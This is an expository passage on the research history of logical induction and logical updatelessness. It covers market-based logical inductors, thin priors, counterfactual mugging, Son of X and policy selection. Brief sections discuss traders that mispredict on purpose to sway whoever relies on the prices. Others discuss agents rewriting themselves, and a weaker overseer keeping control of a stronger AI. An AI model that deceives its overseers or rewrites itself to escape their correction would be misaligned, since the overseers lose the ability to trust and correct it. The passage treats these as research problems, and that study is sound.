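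Each statement's probability is also the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 75 percent means a price of 75 cents, and the reasoner must buy or sell at that price. It trades with programs called traders, which read the price history and place orders. A trader's running time may grow each day, but it must stay within some polynomial in the number of days, such as n² or n³ steps on day n.

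Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the statement joins the list on day 20, the trader has spent $10 by then, which is the most it could have lost. From that day on, every share it buys for 50 cents is certain to be worth $1. The trader exploits the market because its possible loss was limited and its profits grow without limit.

The general definition also assigns values to shares in statements that are still open, one for each way of marking statements true or false that agrees with the list so far and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all such markings and all days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A trader can do this without learning which statements are true. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but can't prove or disprove either one. Ten shares of A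 at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 in total, and they are worth at least $10 once "A or B" is on the list.

A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their construction combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the large trader makes no trades.

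Such prices might not exist if traders could change their orders abruptly. For example, if a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more would profit at any price. The definition therefore requires orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

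### What a logical inductor learns

Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could get rich. For example, if the price of a statement swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and make 20 cents a swing, so the price has to settle down. Similar arguments show that in the limit every theorem has probability 1, every refutable statement has probability 0, and the rest obey the laws of probability.

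Demski's 2012 prior was already coherent in the limit, but a logical inductor's probabilities become sensible earlier. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but there is no general proof that it does. The statement "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write but may take a very long time to check. For large enough n, a logical inductor gives it a probability near 1 by day n, however long the program takes to run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after enough of them had turned out to be right.

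Similarly, if no efficient method predicts very distant digits of pi, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10 percent to such a digit being a 7, and about 50 percent to its being even, until it has the resources to compute the digit. Fallenstein's 2012 model needed a prior that behaved sensibly on distant digits but did not specify one. Logical induction supplies such probabilities, at least while the inductor cannot yet compute the digit.

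It also eases the two-update problem. Conditioning a logical inductor on a new axiom produces a logical inductor for the deductive process with that axiom added. Both ways of learning a truth therefore lead to well-behaved probabilities, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are the same.

The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to be practical, and it cannot be focused on a particular question. Its guarantees hold in the limit, with no computable bound on how long that takes. It has twelve of the seventeen desirable properties that Garrabrant and colleagues list, and no computable method could have all seventeen. Logical induction has lasted as a theory, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, offers it as one way for an agent to judge how likely an unfamiliar program is to cooperate before there is any proof.

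### Facts that traders learn behind the scenes

An agent facing Omega needs probabilities that treat the digit as uncertain but are accurate enough to estimate what each policy would earn. With an ordinary coin, a Bayesian agent can return to its prior for these. A logical inductor has no such prior and instead produces a new set of prices each day. Its early prices leave the digit uncertain but are unreliable about nearly everything else, while sufficiently late ones already reflect the digit. Fixing a policy at an intermediate stage became a separate line of research.

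Hiding the list of proved statements from the market does not solve this, because the traders do mathematics too. A trader can run a program for pi, find that a digit is even, and buy shares in "the digit is even" until the price is close to $1. Benson-Tilsen calls this learning facts "behind the scenes".

Benson-Tilsen's example is the binary digit of pi at position 10^100. An inductor is conditioned on just enough axioms of PA, perhaps the first thousand, to define pi and the position. On day 10, it can do no better than assign a probability of about 50 percent to the digit being 0. By about day 10^100, that probability is close to 0 or 1, whichever is correct, although the inductor still has only the same axioms.

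If the digit is 0, the market on that late day can't provide a reasonable estimate of the probabilities it would have assigned if the computation had returned 1. One can condition on "the digit is 1", but that statement now has a price near zero, and nothing guarantees that the resulting probabilities make sense.

Garrabrant and colleagues had left this question open, using Fermat's last theorem as an example. If someone had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false, the mathematician could have mentioned non-modular elliptic curves. Once the theorem has a proof, however, the rules of logic say that its falsity implies everything, including 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues expected a logical inductor to have reasonable views on such questions while a proof of the theorem was still far off, but they could not prove that it would. An agent faces the same kind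 of question when it considers how it would have treated Omega in a world with a different digit.

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post thought the hidden learning was a serious problem even for an agent that only wants accurate beliefs, because some traders might have their own aims and predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relies on the prices. Logical inductors trust their own judgement in the limit, but the possibility of such traders is a reason not to trust it at any finite time.

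A thin prior, in Benson-Tilsen's terms, would be a computable prior that one can refine by thinking longer without it absorbing more logical facts. It could have some mathematics built in from the start. The agent would then refuse to pay in muggings based on those built-in facts. This is harmless because instability comes from facts the agent learns later, and no earlier version of it wanted to pay in these muggings.

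### Universal inductors

Garrabrant's first idea for a logically updateless agent was to start with a universal inductor, which is a logical inductor with no axioms, whose deductive process never produces anything. It assigns probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s. To use it for arithmetic, one pairs each position with a statement and reads 1 as true and 0 as false. MIRI (2016) listed a post on universal inductors among its new research in the October newsletter.

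A universal inductor was attractive as a prior for UDT because it has a proper probability distribution every day, which makes its conditional probabilities easier to work with. The prices of an ordinary logical inductor become coherent only in the limit. A universal inductor can also take on any consistent theory by conditioning. Conditioning it each day on the theorems of PA found so far makes it a logical inductor for PA, and doing the same with the theorems of set theory would make it one for set theory.

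A universal inductor gives the consistent lists of truth values positive probability in the limit. The Solomonoff distribution had failed at this step because it gives them zero probability.

Under this scheme, a theorem looks like an observation. A UDT agent could use the unconditioned distribution to choose a policy that gives a response to each list of theorems it might see, and never condition on the list it actually saw. After the logical induction paper, Garrabrant thought a logically updateless version of UDT was the most fruitful goal, and expected universal inductors to be the better framework for it.

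It was unclear how arbitrary such a prior would be, because Garrabrant did not know whether any two universal inductors agree in the limit to within a constant factor on every finite string. If they don't, two agents built to the same specification could disagree without bound about which possibilities matter.

### An agent that already knows pi

Garrabrant tried to build an agent with two parts. A deductive process outputs a batch of logical facts, and a decision process chooses a policy that assigns an answer of 0 or 1 to each possible batch. Every infinite string is a possible world, and the agent can compute how much it values a world from a finite part of the string.

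The decision process groups the possible worlds by the policy it outputs in them. It then computes each group's average utility, weighting the worlds by the universal inductor's probabilities, and picks the policy whose group has the highest average. This is UDT 1.1 with the universal inductor as its prior and theorems in place of observations.

Suppose Omega uses a digit of pi that is in fact even. If the prior gave even and odd equal weight, paying would be worth $450, as before. But a powerful universal inductor's probabilities already reflect the digits of pi, even if it hasn't been given PA. A short program can print the digits of pi forever, while a string that matches pi for a long way and then departs from it needs a longer program, which must also specify where the change occurs and what it is. A typical position among the first 10,000 digits takes about 13 extra bits to write down.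 If each extra bit halves a string's weight, the altered string gets roughly a ten-thousandth of the weight of the true one. The inductor therefore assigns a high probability to the true next digit after a long run of pi's digits.

Suppose that, among worlds whose earlier digits match pi, the prior gives 99.9 percent to the digit being even. Paying Omega is then worth

0.999 × (−$100) + 0.001 × $1,000 = −$98.90

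and the agent refuses. It would have refused at any probability above 10/11, or about 91 percent. The agent has been careful never to condition on the digit, but the prior it uses contained the digit from the start.

According to Garrabrant, universal induction describes uncertainty about which theory one is in, but the problem called for uncertainty about what computations output. If Omega bases its game on a statement that PA can neither prove nor refute, no trader can settle the statement by computing. A logical inductor for PA therefore keeps the statement's probability away from 0 and 1 forever, and the agent can plan for both possibilities. But every consistent theory with enough arithmetic to compute a given digit of pi gives the same answer, so an agent can be entirely unsure which axioms hold and still have no doubt about the digit.

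Many of the priors from 2012 to 2015 were distributions over complete theories, and Garrabrant now considered that line of research "mostly a distraction" from uncertainty about computations. A commenter defended it, saying that asking what an oracle for the halting problem would output had been a useful stand-in for asking what a very long computation would output, even if it was time to move on.

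### Taking the 5 or the 10

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (April 2017), Garrabrant set aside universal inductors and asked what goes wrong when an agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the value of its actions. The first obstacle is that the agent never observes what its untaken actions would have earned. Suppose it can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It may take the $5 forever if one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and bets that taking the $10 would earn nothing. Bets conditional on an action are void if the agent doesn't take that action, so the trader never loses money. *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes an agent that gives traders each possible action as an input and asks for separate predictions. This agent probably has the same weakness, since it scores only the predictions for the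 action it takes.

The usual remedy is exploration. The agent takes any action to which the market assigns a probability below some small ε, and so gathers evidence about it. An agent that makes many decisions may eventually take a disastrous action while exploring, but in the simple game it learns to take the 10.

Exploration causes another difficulty when a predictor is involved. Suppose the agent earns the amount it takes, plus a bonus of 100 times the probability the predictor assigned to its taking the 5. If the predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, it cannot foresee when the agent will explore, so the bonus is the same whichever action the agent explores. The 10 therefore always looks better by 5, and the agent settles on it. It earns about 10 a round, whereas consistently taking the 5 would earn about 105.

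Garrabrant removes this difficulty by giving the predictor a far more powerful logical inductor, called Q, which predicts the exploration. Exploring the 5 now earns about 105 and exploring the 10 earns about 10, so the agent learns to take the 5. (Garrabrant writes that it converges on the 10, which must be a slip.) The second obstacle remains even with this predictor.

### The hidden bit

Each round now has a bit b, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows b before it acts, and the predictor does not learn it until long afterwards. The predictor can, however, work out exactly what the agent would do if someone fed it a false value of b. The agent's utility is

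U = ( A + b × 100 × Q(A = 5 | b = 0) ) / 1000

where A is the amount it takes, 5 or 10, and Q(A = 5 | b = 0) is the probability the predictor gives to its taking the 5 when b is 0. Dividing by 1000 only changes the scale, so it can be dropped, and R can stand for the bonus of 100. When b is 1, the agent earns R on top of what it takes, provided the predictor is sure that it would have taken the 5 had b been 0.

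With an accurate predictor, the four policies compare as follows before anyone knows b:

| Policy | Earns if b = 0 | Earns if b = 1 | Average | Average if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take 5 | 5 | 5 + R | 5 + R/2 | 55 |
| Take 10 only if b = 1 | 5 | 10 + R | 7.5 + R/2 | 57.5 |
| Take 10 only if b = 0 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If R is more than 5, taking the 10 only when b is 1 earns more than always taking it. In Garrabrant's version R is 100, so the better policy earns almost six times as much.

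The learning agent nevertheless ends up almost always taking the 10. On a day when b is 0, there is no bonus to win, and the agent has learned from such days that taking the 10 yields 5 more. On a day when b is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if b were 0. Its present action does not change that, so taking the 10 again yields 5 more. The predictor correctly predicts that the agent would take the 10 if b were 0, so the agent receives almost no bonus and earns about 10 a day.

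Playing more rounds doesn't help. The cost of taking the 5 falls on days when b is 0, the benefit comes on days when b is 1, and the agent never adds the two together, because by the time it compares actions it has already updated on b. (*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* instead scores each strategy by its average over a whole sequence of problems.)

The bits of b are closer to coin tosses than to digits of pi, because Garrabrant makes each one a statement independent of PA and gives it a random truth value. The agent's deductive process includes the first n bits by day n, and its prices must also not be exploitable by traders that can look those bits up. These traders stand in for traders that have privately finished a computation. Their trades make the market's prices reflect b in a way that the agent cannot remove.

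If b were an ordinary observation, a Bayesian agent would go back to its prior, which gives b equal chances of being 0 or 1, and choose the third policy in the table. Garrabrant knew of no way to do the same with a logical inductor. In this artificial game, the previous day's prices would not yet reflect the value of b, because the bits arrive on schedule. Real computations have no such schedule, since different traders may compute or guess the same result on different days.

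Garrabrant argues that people face versions of this game all the time. Someone who declines to answer questions only when they have something to hide gives the secret away by declining. It can be worth also declining when they have nothing to hide, despite the social drawbacks, so that a refusal reveals nothing when they do have a secret. Similarly, if a poker player bets heavily only on strong hands, opponents will fold, so the player has a reason to bet heavily on some weak hands too and accept the losses.

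Garrabrant was more worried about reflective stability. An agent that does not yet know b, but knows it will take the 10 either way, would rather commit to taking the 5. If R is 100, committing raises its expected earnings from 10 to 55, so it has good reason to rewrite itself if it can. Studying only the original decision theory would then be little help in predicting what the rewritten agent would do.

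## Why the problem was called central, 2017 to 2018

Garrabrant's worry about agents that rewrite themselves applies beyond the game with the hidden bit. By March 2017, Benson-Tilsen had given a general argument for it in the post that posed thin priors as an open problem. The post treats reflective stability as the most basic way to contain instrumental goals, which are goals an agent adopts only because they serve its other goals. An agent that wants to replace its own way of deciding has acquired such a goal, whether or not its designers meant it to. Benson-Tilsen thought a safe agent arguably has to avoid this in some form.

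### Learning as a change of goals

The argument goes as follows.

1. An agent's observations always fit more than one possible world. It therefore has to trade off what happens in one world against what happens in another, and the weight it gives a world is in effect how much it cares about that world.
2. Learning changes the weights. An agent that sees heads stops giving any weight to the world where the coin landed tails.
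3. Changed weights act like changed goals. Before the toss, the agent would give up $100 in the heads world for $1,000 in the tails world. After seeing heads, it would not.
4. The earlier agent therefore has a reason to bind the later one, by making a commitment or rewriting itself.
5. An agent with limited computing power also has to give weight to worlds that contain a hidden contradiction, and running a computation removes that weight just as looking at a coin does.
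6. An agent that updates on its computations therefore has the same reason to bind its later self.

A fixed prior avoids the conflict with coins, but nobody knew how to construct one for computations.

The argument depends most on the claim that changed weights act like changed goals, which is also the easiest claim to dispute. One could object that the agent has only ever cared about the real world and has just found out which world that is. Benson-Tilsen replies that there is no obvious way to split an agent into a fixed concern for the real world and a separate uncertainty about which world is real. Evidence never narrows the possibilities down to one, so the agent must rely on something like a preference for simple worlds, which no observation requires it to have. The formula for expected utility supports this reply because it multiplies probability by utility, so halving a world's probability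 affects the agent's choices exactly as halving the stakes in that world would.

Changed weights do not always cause a conflict, though. Suppose someone offers the agent $10 for naming the face of the coin after looking at it. The best plan before the toss is to name whichever face comes up, and an agent that has seen heads and updated will still want to say "heads". To see why Omega's game is different, write the value of a policy π under the prior as

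½ × U(heads, π) + ½ × U(tails, π)

In the bet, the agent's answer to heads affects only the first term, so an agent that drops the second term picks the same answer. In counterfactual mugging, Omega looks at the answer to heads before paying out on tails, so the answer affects both terms and dropping the second changes which answer is best.

The earlier agent therefore has a reason to bind the later one only if its payoff in one world depends on what it would do in another. That happens when predictors, copies or other people reason about the agent. Benson-Tilsen introduces this condition through the example of a counterfactual mugging and does not list it as a premise. The condition is harder to meet with a logical coin, because someone has to estimate what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different. Dai had doubted since 2009 that this question has a definite answer.

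### What a thin prior would have to do

Benson-Tilsen wants a thin prior to absorb no logical facts as the agent thinks longer, meaning that it should not start to penalise worlds that violate them. This requirement could be relaxed to "updateless enough", judged by whether the resulting agent is reflectively stable. The prior also has to represent what different policies would lead to, since the agent will use it to compare them. It must also let the agent benefit from computations, because the world is too complicated to plan for without them.

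Finally, the prior has to be thin, not just small. A small prior is a finite set of beliefs the agent computes once and uses to decide what to compute next. Such an agent is probably stable in a trivial sense, but all anyone can say about its behaviour is that it does whatever looked best at one early moment. Benson-Tilsen would still accept a small prior if people understood it well enough for alignment purposes.

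The demands for ignorance and for knowledge of consequences are in tension. How Omega's program works and whether a digit of pi is even or odd are both facts about computations. A thin prior would have to include the first and leave the second open, but the post gives no rule for telling such facts apart.

Universal inductors fail the first demand because their traders eventually compute facts such as the 10^100th binary digit of pi. Under a thin prior, the probability of that digit being 0 would stay near 50 percent however long the agent thought. It would change only when the agent conditioned on the output of the program for pi, and the prior would still give sensible probabilities if that output were different.

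A thin prior might be an ordinary probability distribution over infinite lists of truth values. It might also be something more general, a function P that takes a finite list o of results of computations and returns probabilities. P[o](φ) would then be the agent's best guess about φ in a world where the computations come out as o specifies, even if some of those results are false. The general version reduces to a single distribution if it always obeys the usual rule for conditioning,

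P[o, ψ](φ) = P[o](φ and ψ) / P[o](ψ)

where "o, ψ" is the list with ψ added. Benson-Tilsen allows the function to break this rule, as causal reasoning does. Seeing a barometer fall makes a storm more likely, for example, but pushing the needle down by hand does not. This freedom could be useful with a false result, because the rule divides by the result's probability, which is close to zero once the agent's beliefs reflect the truth.

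In ordinary probability theory, the standard way to use some information without adding any more is to choose the distribution with maximum entropy. If all you know about a die roll is that it was even, this gives 2, 4 and 6 a probability of one third each. Nobody had an equivalent for the results of computations. Working out what a result implies requires more computation, and Benson-Tilsen wondered how one can "meta-think without doing any actual thinking". There may also be no uniquely right answer, since what would be true if a computation came out differently could depend partly on human judgement.

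### Beliefs or decisions

Paul Christiano replied that the hidden learning of traders matters, but that it seemed more natural to study it as a problem about belief. He warned that some traders might predict badly on purpose, a danger that remains even after the market has run long enough to learn every logical fact that the agent's designers know. He was also more hopeful about finding a prior, because human judgement should be less of an obstacle if one asks only for a prior that is not actively bad, instead of the correct one.

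Benson-Tilsen agreed that the version about belief is probably more widely useful, for example in informed oversight, the problem of how a supervisor can check the work of a system that knows more than the supervisor does. But the version about decisions was also appealing because it looked like a paradox. An agent that has to learn logical facts apparently cannot keep fixed how much it cares about each world, though it seems natural that it should. Benson-Tilsen even wondered whether maximising expected utility might be the wrong ideal.

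Solving Christiano's problem of dishonest traders would not solve logical updatelessness. If every trader were honest, the market would correctly price "the digit is even" at close to $1, and an agent that relied on that price would still refuse Omega's request. It is easier to imagine that progress on logical updatelessness would help with dishonest traders, because a prior that learns only when the agent explicitly conditions it would give them fewer ways to avoid detection.

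### A limited agent in charge of a powerful one

In October 2017, Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* connected the problem to alignment. Robust delegation, which Garrabrant first called "subagent alignment", is a group of problems about how a limited agent can direct a more powerful one. The limited agent starts out in control because it designs the powerful one, but staying in control may be hard. In most applications, the limited agent is a person and the powerful one is an AI. Besides informed oversight, the group includes value learning, where the AI has to work out what the person wants, and corrigibility, where it has to let people correct it.

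In the toy models where updatelessness works, the agent is logically omniscient. It makes observations, but its reasoning never improves. It can therefore choose a policy once, at the start, and its later selves can follow that policy blindly, so the initial agent is in effect the only one making decisions.

An agent gets smarter as it learns mathematics. Its early self cannot write down a response to every set of theorems it might prove, so it has to choose a complicated program for its later self to run. Garrabrant argued that this makes computed facts much harder to handle than observed ones, because the early agent hands control to a more powerful agent that it does not understand, rather than to a simple policy that it does.

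Reflective stability requires that the early and late agents never want different things. According to Garrabrant, this is possible only if a single centre of control governs the agent throughout its life. The centre must be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the late agent must keep using all its extra power on the centre's behalf. A thin prior is one candidate.

People who build an AI smarter than themselves are in much the same position as the early agent. The comparison also shows that alignment can fail for reasons other than a badly stated goal. The early and late agents both want dollars and agree on what a dollar is, but they disagree about paying Omega. But the early agent wants its successor to keep acting as if the digit were uncertain, whereas someone who hands work to an AI usually wants it to correct their mistakes, including mistakes in arithmetic. A solution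 to one problem therefore need not solve the other.

### The problem's place in *Embedded Agency*

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey that first appeared online in 2018, places the problem among those raised by embedded agents, meaning agents that are part of the world they act on. Such an agent is smaller than that world, can think about itself, and is made of parts it can change. The survey divides the resulting puzzles into decision theory, models of the world, robust delegation, and keeping an agent's parts from working against one another. Under decision theory, it lists logical updatelessness as one of three major open problems. The other two are logical counterfactuals and environments that contain copies or predictions of the agent.

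They introduce updatelessness with a card game. Alice draws a card that is either high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own payoff rewards him for stating his true belief, and he is good at reasoning about Alice. If Alice draws a low card, showing it brings p down to 0 and costs her nothing. But if she shows low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is high, and she then loses $1. With equal chances of high and low, her expected losses are

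show low cards: ½ × $0 + ½ × $1 = $0.50

never show a card: ½ × $0.25 + ½ × $0.25 = $0.25

Before the deal, Alice would like to commit to never showing a card. Once she holds a low one, she would rather show it.

Demski and Garrabrant call this game equivalent to counterfactual mugging, but it doesn't need Omega. It also has a natural logical version, in which the parity of a digit of pi determines the card, and Alice can compute the digit but Bob can't. Because Bob is unsure of the digit himself, he can consider how Alice would behave in each case without altering her program.

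A UDT agent in Alice's place keeps the secret, but UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an embedded agent can do this, because it must be able to think of possibilities it had not considered before. They return to the difficulty when they discuss robust delegation, because UDT leaves the huge task of comparing policies to the agent's smaller, earlier self.

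They suggest that the earlier self needs a way to trust the later self to pursue its goals without predicting exactly what the later self will do. They call this Vingean reflection. Similarly, someone driving to a new city plans the route but not every step after arriving. Standard Bayesian theory cannot describe this kind of trust, because a logically omniscient agent that knows its later self will act rationally can also work out what that self will do. The results at the time covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome.

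One passage in the survey seems to contradict Benson-Tilsen. Demski and Garrabrant say Bayesian updating keeps an agent's actions on Monday from working against its actions on Tuesday, whereas Benson-Tilsen thinks updating puts the earlier and later agents in conflict. The betting arguments for Bayesian updating concern ordinary bets, like the $10 bet on the coin, whose payoffs do not depend on what the agent would have done in another world. For such bets, updating does keep the agent's actions on different days from conflicting. An embedded agent cannot count on facing only such bets, because others may predict what it will do. It also lacks the computing power to be fully Bayesian about mathematics.

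Garrabrant's 2017 post calls logical updatelessness one of the central open problems in decision theory. The survey is more cautious about what follows for AI. Demski and Garrabrant worry that developers will build powerful systems while relying on confused concepts of what an agent is. They do not expect a future system to cause harm because it is bad at counterfactuals, and they compare their work to science rather than engineering. They leave aside the longer argument over whether AI developers need these insights, and acknowledge in a footnote that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search without them.

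### Planning around one's own refusal

Many philosophers would deny that an agent that refuses Omega is in conflict with itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes three ways to approach a series of choices, using the story of Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and still sail home. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes it will follow through. A naive Ulysses sails unrestrained and ends up staying on the island. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want later and plans around that, so a sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied to the mast. A resolute chooser sticks to the plan that looked best at the start.

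Suppose each of them knows about Omega's game before the toss and has no way to bind itself:

| Chooser | Plan before the toss | Action on heads | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pay | Refuses | $0 |
| Sophisticated | Refuse | Refuses | $0 |
| Resolute | Pay | Pays | $450 |

Only the naive chooser breaks its plan. The sophisticated chooser foresees that it will refuse to pay, plans accordingly, and does what it planned. Philosophers call sticking to a plan in this way dynamic consistency, and an agent can have it without ever paying.

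Resolute choice comes closest to what an updateless agent does. Edward McClennen, who proposed it in 1990, described it as a cooperative arrangement between an agent's present self and its future selves. The 2013 paper *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* contrasts this with sophisticated choice, the game-theoretic solution when the selves do not cooperate, and questions whether resolute choice is psychologically feasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more basic objection that it is hard to see what choosing against one's own preferences could mean, since an agent that cares about keeping to its plans should already have preferences that reflect this.

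An updateless agent can answer this objection more easily than a resolute one can. It still gives weight to the tails world after seeing heads, so it prefers to pay. It also needs no earlier plan, so it pays even in Nesov's original story, where the agent first hears of the game after the toss and a resolute chooser would have no plan to stick to.

The objection shows that refusing to pay is compatible with dynamic consistency, but reflective stability requires more. Before the toss, a sophisticated chooser would still pay to become an agent that pays Omega. It keeps to its plan only because it has ruled out the better plan, which it knows it would not carry out. The same holds when a digit of pi that the chooser has not yet computed replaces the coin toss.

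A defender of sophisticated choice can accept all this and deny that it is a fault. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued this way in 2004 about a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but she loses 10 if she takes infinitely many pieces. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every one. If Eve could bind herself, she would take only finitely many. They concluded that the trouble is that she cannot bind herself, not the theory that guides her choices.

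In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) calls this defence the Binding Principle and rejects it. It resembles an older defence that relied on agents being able to choose at random, and Meacham thinks it fails for similar reasons. Without the principle, we can fault a decision theory if its followers would do better following another. Meacham's test for this, taken from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, treats the choice of a decision theory as one more decision. A theory is self-recommending if its own rules rank it among the best choices.

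Evidential decision theory fails in a game with two transparent boxes. The second always holds $1,000, and the first holds $1 million if a nearly perfect predictor expected the agent to leave the second behind. An evidential agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, so it usually gets $1,000. If it chose a rule in advance, it would expect to get far more by always taking only the first box. Counterfactual mugging gives the same kind of result.

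Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that no theory that fails this test can be correct. A correct theory forbids only what is irrational, but a theory that fails the test forbids its own use, and using the correct theory of rational choice cannot be irrational. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a theory is correct, because a theory that permits every option also passes. Pettigrew finds that ordinary expected utility theory recommends itself while many rivals do not. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, in *Choosing How to Choose*, find that theories that allow for attitudes to risk also fail to recommend themselves. These results do not help an agent that refuses Omega, because they assume that the state of the world is independent of what the agent chooses.

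The changing-care argument fits awkwardly with this test. Meacham does not expect a theory to recommend itself to someone whose goals are about to change, such as a person who values happiness now but will later care only about money. If updating literally changed an agent's goals, its wish to bind its later self would be no evidence against its decision theory. Meacham avoids this conclusion by treating ordinary Bayesian updating as learning that leaves the agent's utilities fixed, so a change in goals cannot excuse a theory that fails the test.

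Neither version of the test covers facts that an agent learns by computation. Meacham's version requires the agent to expect that it will learn by conditioning, and nobody knew how to make a limited reasoner learn mathematics that way. Pettigrew concedes that it might be wrong to use a correct theory that was too demanding for the agent, but he excludes this case by assuming that the agent always succeeds in picking an option the theory permits, which an agent with limited computing power cannot assume about itself.

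Sophisticated choice has a similar difficulty. Ulysses can plan around the sirens because he knows what he will do when he hears them. When the problem involves a single digit of pi, the early agent also knows that it will refuse if the digit is even. But to plan backwards from everything it might compute, it would have to predict the choices of a later self that reasons better than it does.

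## Partial solutions that fix a policy early, 2016 to 2018

An early agent could think for a limited time, pick the program it expects to do best, and hand every later decision to that program. It then may not have to predict what a smarter successor will choose. The AI in Slepnev's 2012 argument did this for a single bet when it wrote a program to face Omega. From 2016 to 2018, people working on the problem tried to turn this step into a general way of making decisions.

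### Son of X

"Son of X" means the agent that X would turn itself into if it could. The usual example is Newcomb's problem, which is the same as the earlier game with two transparent boxes, except that the box that may hold $1 million is closed. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) takes both boxes, because its choice cannot change what is already in them. But if it hears of the game before the predictor examines it, it will rewrite itself to take only the closed box. The rewritten agent is called Son of CDT.

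Garrabrant argued in 2016 that a logically updateless agent is the Son of some agent X with very little computing power. The part of an agent that chooses the policy is itself a computation, so it cannot avoid knowing the results of all computations, but it can be limited to very little computing power. It then chooses how to respond to the results of computations it cannot yet run. A table with a row for every combination of results would be far too long, but a program can compute the results and act on them. Any program is also a policy of this kind, since an agent can run it and follow its output. Choosing a policy for future computations is therefore the same as choosing a program to run once there is more computing power, which is what X does when it creates its Son.

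Such an agent is stable only because of how Garrabrant defined it. If the chosen program later rewrites itself, it does so because X chose a program that would, and this is true even if X chose foolishly. Benson-Tilsen made the same complaint about small priors, an idea the post credits to Christiano and describes as roughly equivalent to Son of X.

Garrabrant also found Son of X hard to study, because one has to work out what X would build and then what that agent would do. People usually understand Son of X much less well than X. There is also little reason to want Son of X except that X wants it, and Garrabrant remarked that an agent with other merits would probably have its own name.

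Christiano did not see why any of this made X bad to build. He argued that if people trust X's decisions, they should trust its decision to replace itself, and that they are in trouble anyway if they don't. This is a fair reply if X has good judgement, but X makes this decision when it knows least, so people would have to trust what it does with very little computation.

Another commenter proposed dropping the idea of one early agent in charge. The versions of an agent would share only a fixed definition of what they value, and would otherwise cooperate as unrelated agents would. Dai asked how anyone knew that such cooperation was possible in general, and the commenter admitted to being thoroughly confused about how to define the values.

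In 2011 Dai had proposed UDT2, which is similar to Garrabrant's scheme, but found it hard to decide how long the early agent should think. If it thinks too briefly, its probabilities are noisy and it may choose a terrible program, but if it thinks too long, it learns facts that it would have done better to leave out of the choice. Dai also worried that rival AI developers would each cut the thinking short so that their own AI could commit first.

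Garrabrant planned to make the thinking time adjustable by varying which stage of a logical inductor the agent uses. Garrabrant hoped to prove that the agent does well if the stage is late enough and the problems are far enough along in a sequence. Garrabrant did not expect this to solve logical updatelessness, but thought it might show what a solution would achieve.

### Choosing a policy by early prices

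To choose a policy, an agent needs to know what it would earn under each one, which turned out to be difficult even with ordinary coins. *The Happy Dance Problem*, a post from November 2017, describes an agent with an even chance of receiving $1,000. If the money arrives, the agent can do a happy dance, which is embarrassing enough to be as bad as losing $100. Dancing doesn't affect whether the money arrives. The agent expects that it will probably dance if it gets the money, so its prior is 50 percent for no money, 40 percent for money and a dance, and 10 percent for money without a dance.

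One way to evaluate the policy "if there is money, dance" is to rule out the only outcome that violates it, money without a dance. The probability of money and a dance is then 0.4/0.9, or 44 percent, and the policy is worth $400. Evaluating "if there is money, don't dance" the same way gives money without a dance a probability of 0.1/0.6, or 17 percent, and the policy a value of about $167. The agent decides to dance because refusing seems to make the money less likely.

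The post's remedy, which came mainly from Garrabrant, is to treat "the agent's code dances when it sees money" as a statement that is true or false in every world, including those without money. Assuming it is false then removes as much probability from the worlds without money as from the worlds with it. Not dancing is worth $500 and dancing $450, so the agent doesn't dance. If a predictor hands out money according to the agent's policy, the prior can include that connection. The post leaves open where the agent would get its beliefs about such connections.

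Two weeks later, Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gave a definite algorithm that uses a logical inductor at two stages. When the agent faces problem number n, it

1. runs the inductor to an early stage f(n), which could be as small as the logarithm of n;
2. uses the prices at that stage to estimate what each policy on a finite list would earn, and selects the best;
3. runs the inductor on to stage n and gives the later prices to the selected policy, which outputs an action.

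With m standing for f(n), the selection in step 2 is

argmax over p of E_m[ U(x) | f(x) = m, and the policy for x is p ]

where E_m is an expected value according to the prices at stage m. The formula has x in place of n because n may be too long a number to appear in any statement the early market trades. The agent instead asks how the policy would do on some unspecified problem x with the same early stage. When the policy runs, it can look at the real n.

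Each policy is a program that takes the later prices as input. One policy is to take whichever action looks best given those prices, as an ordinary agent with a logical inductor would. Another is to pay Omega regardless of the prices. If the list can include any program, this method differs little from Son of X. But Demski found that most of the interesting policies were quick to run and relied on the computation behind the later prices.

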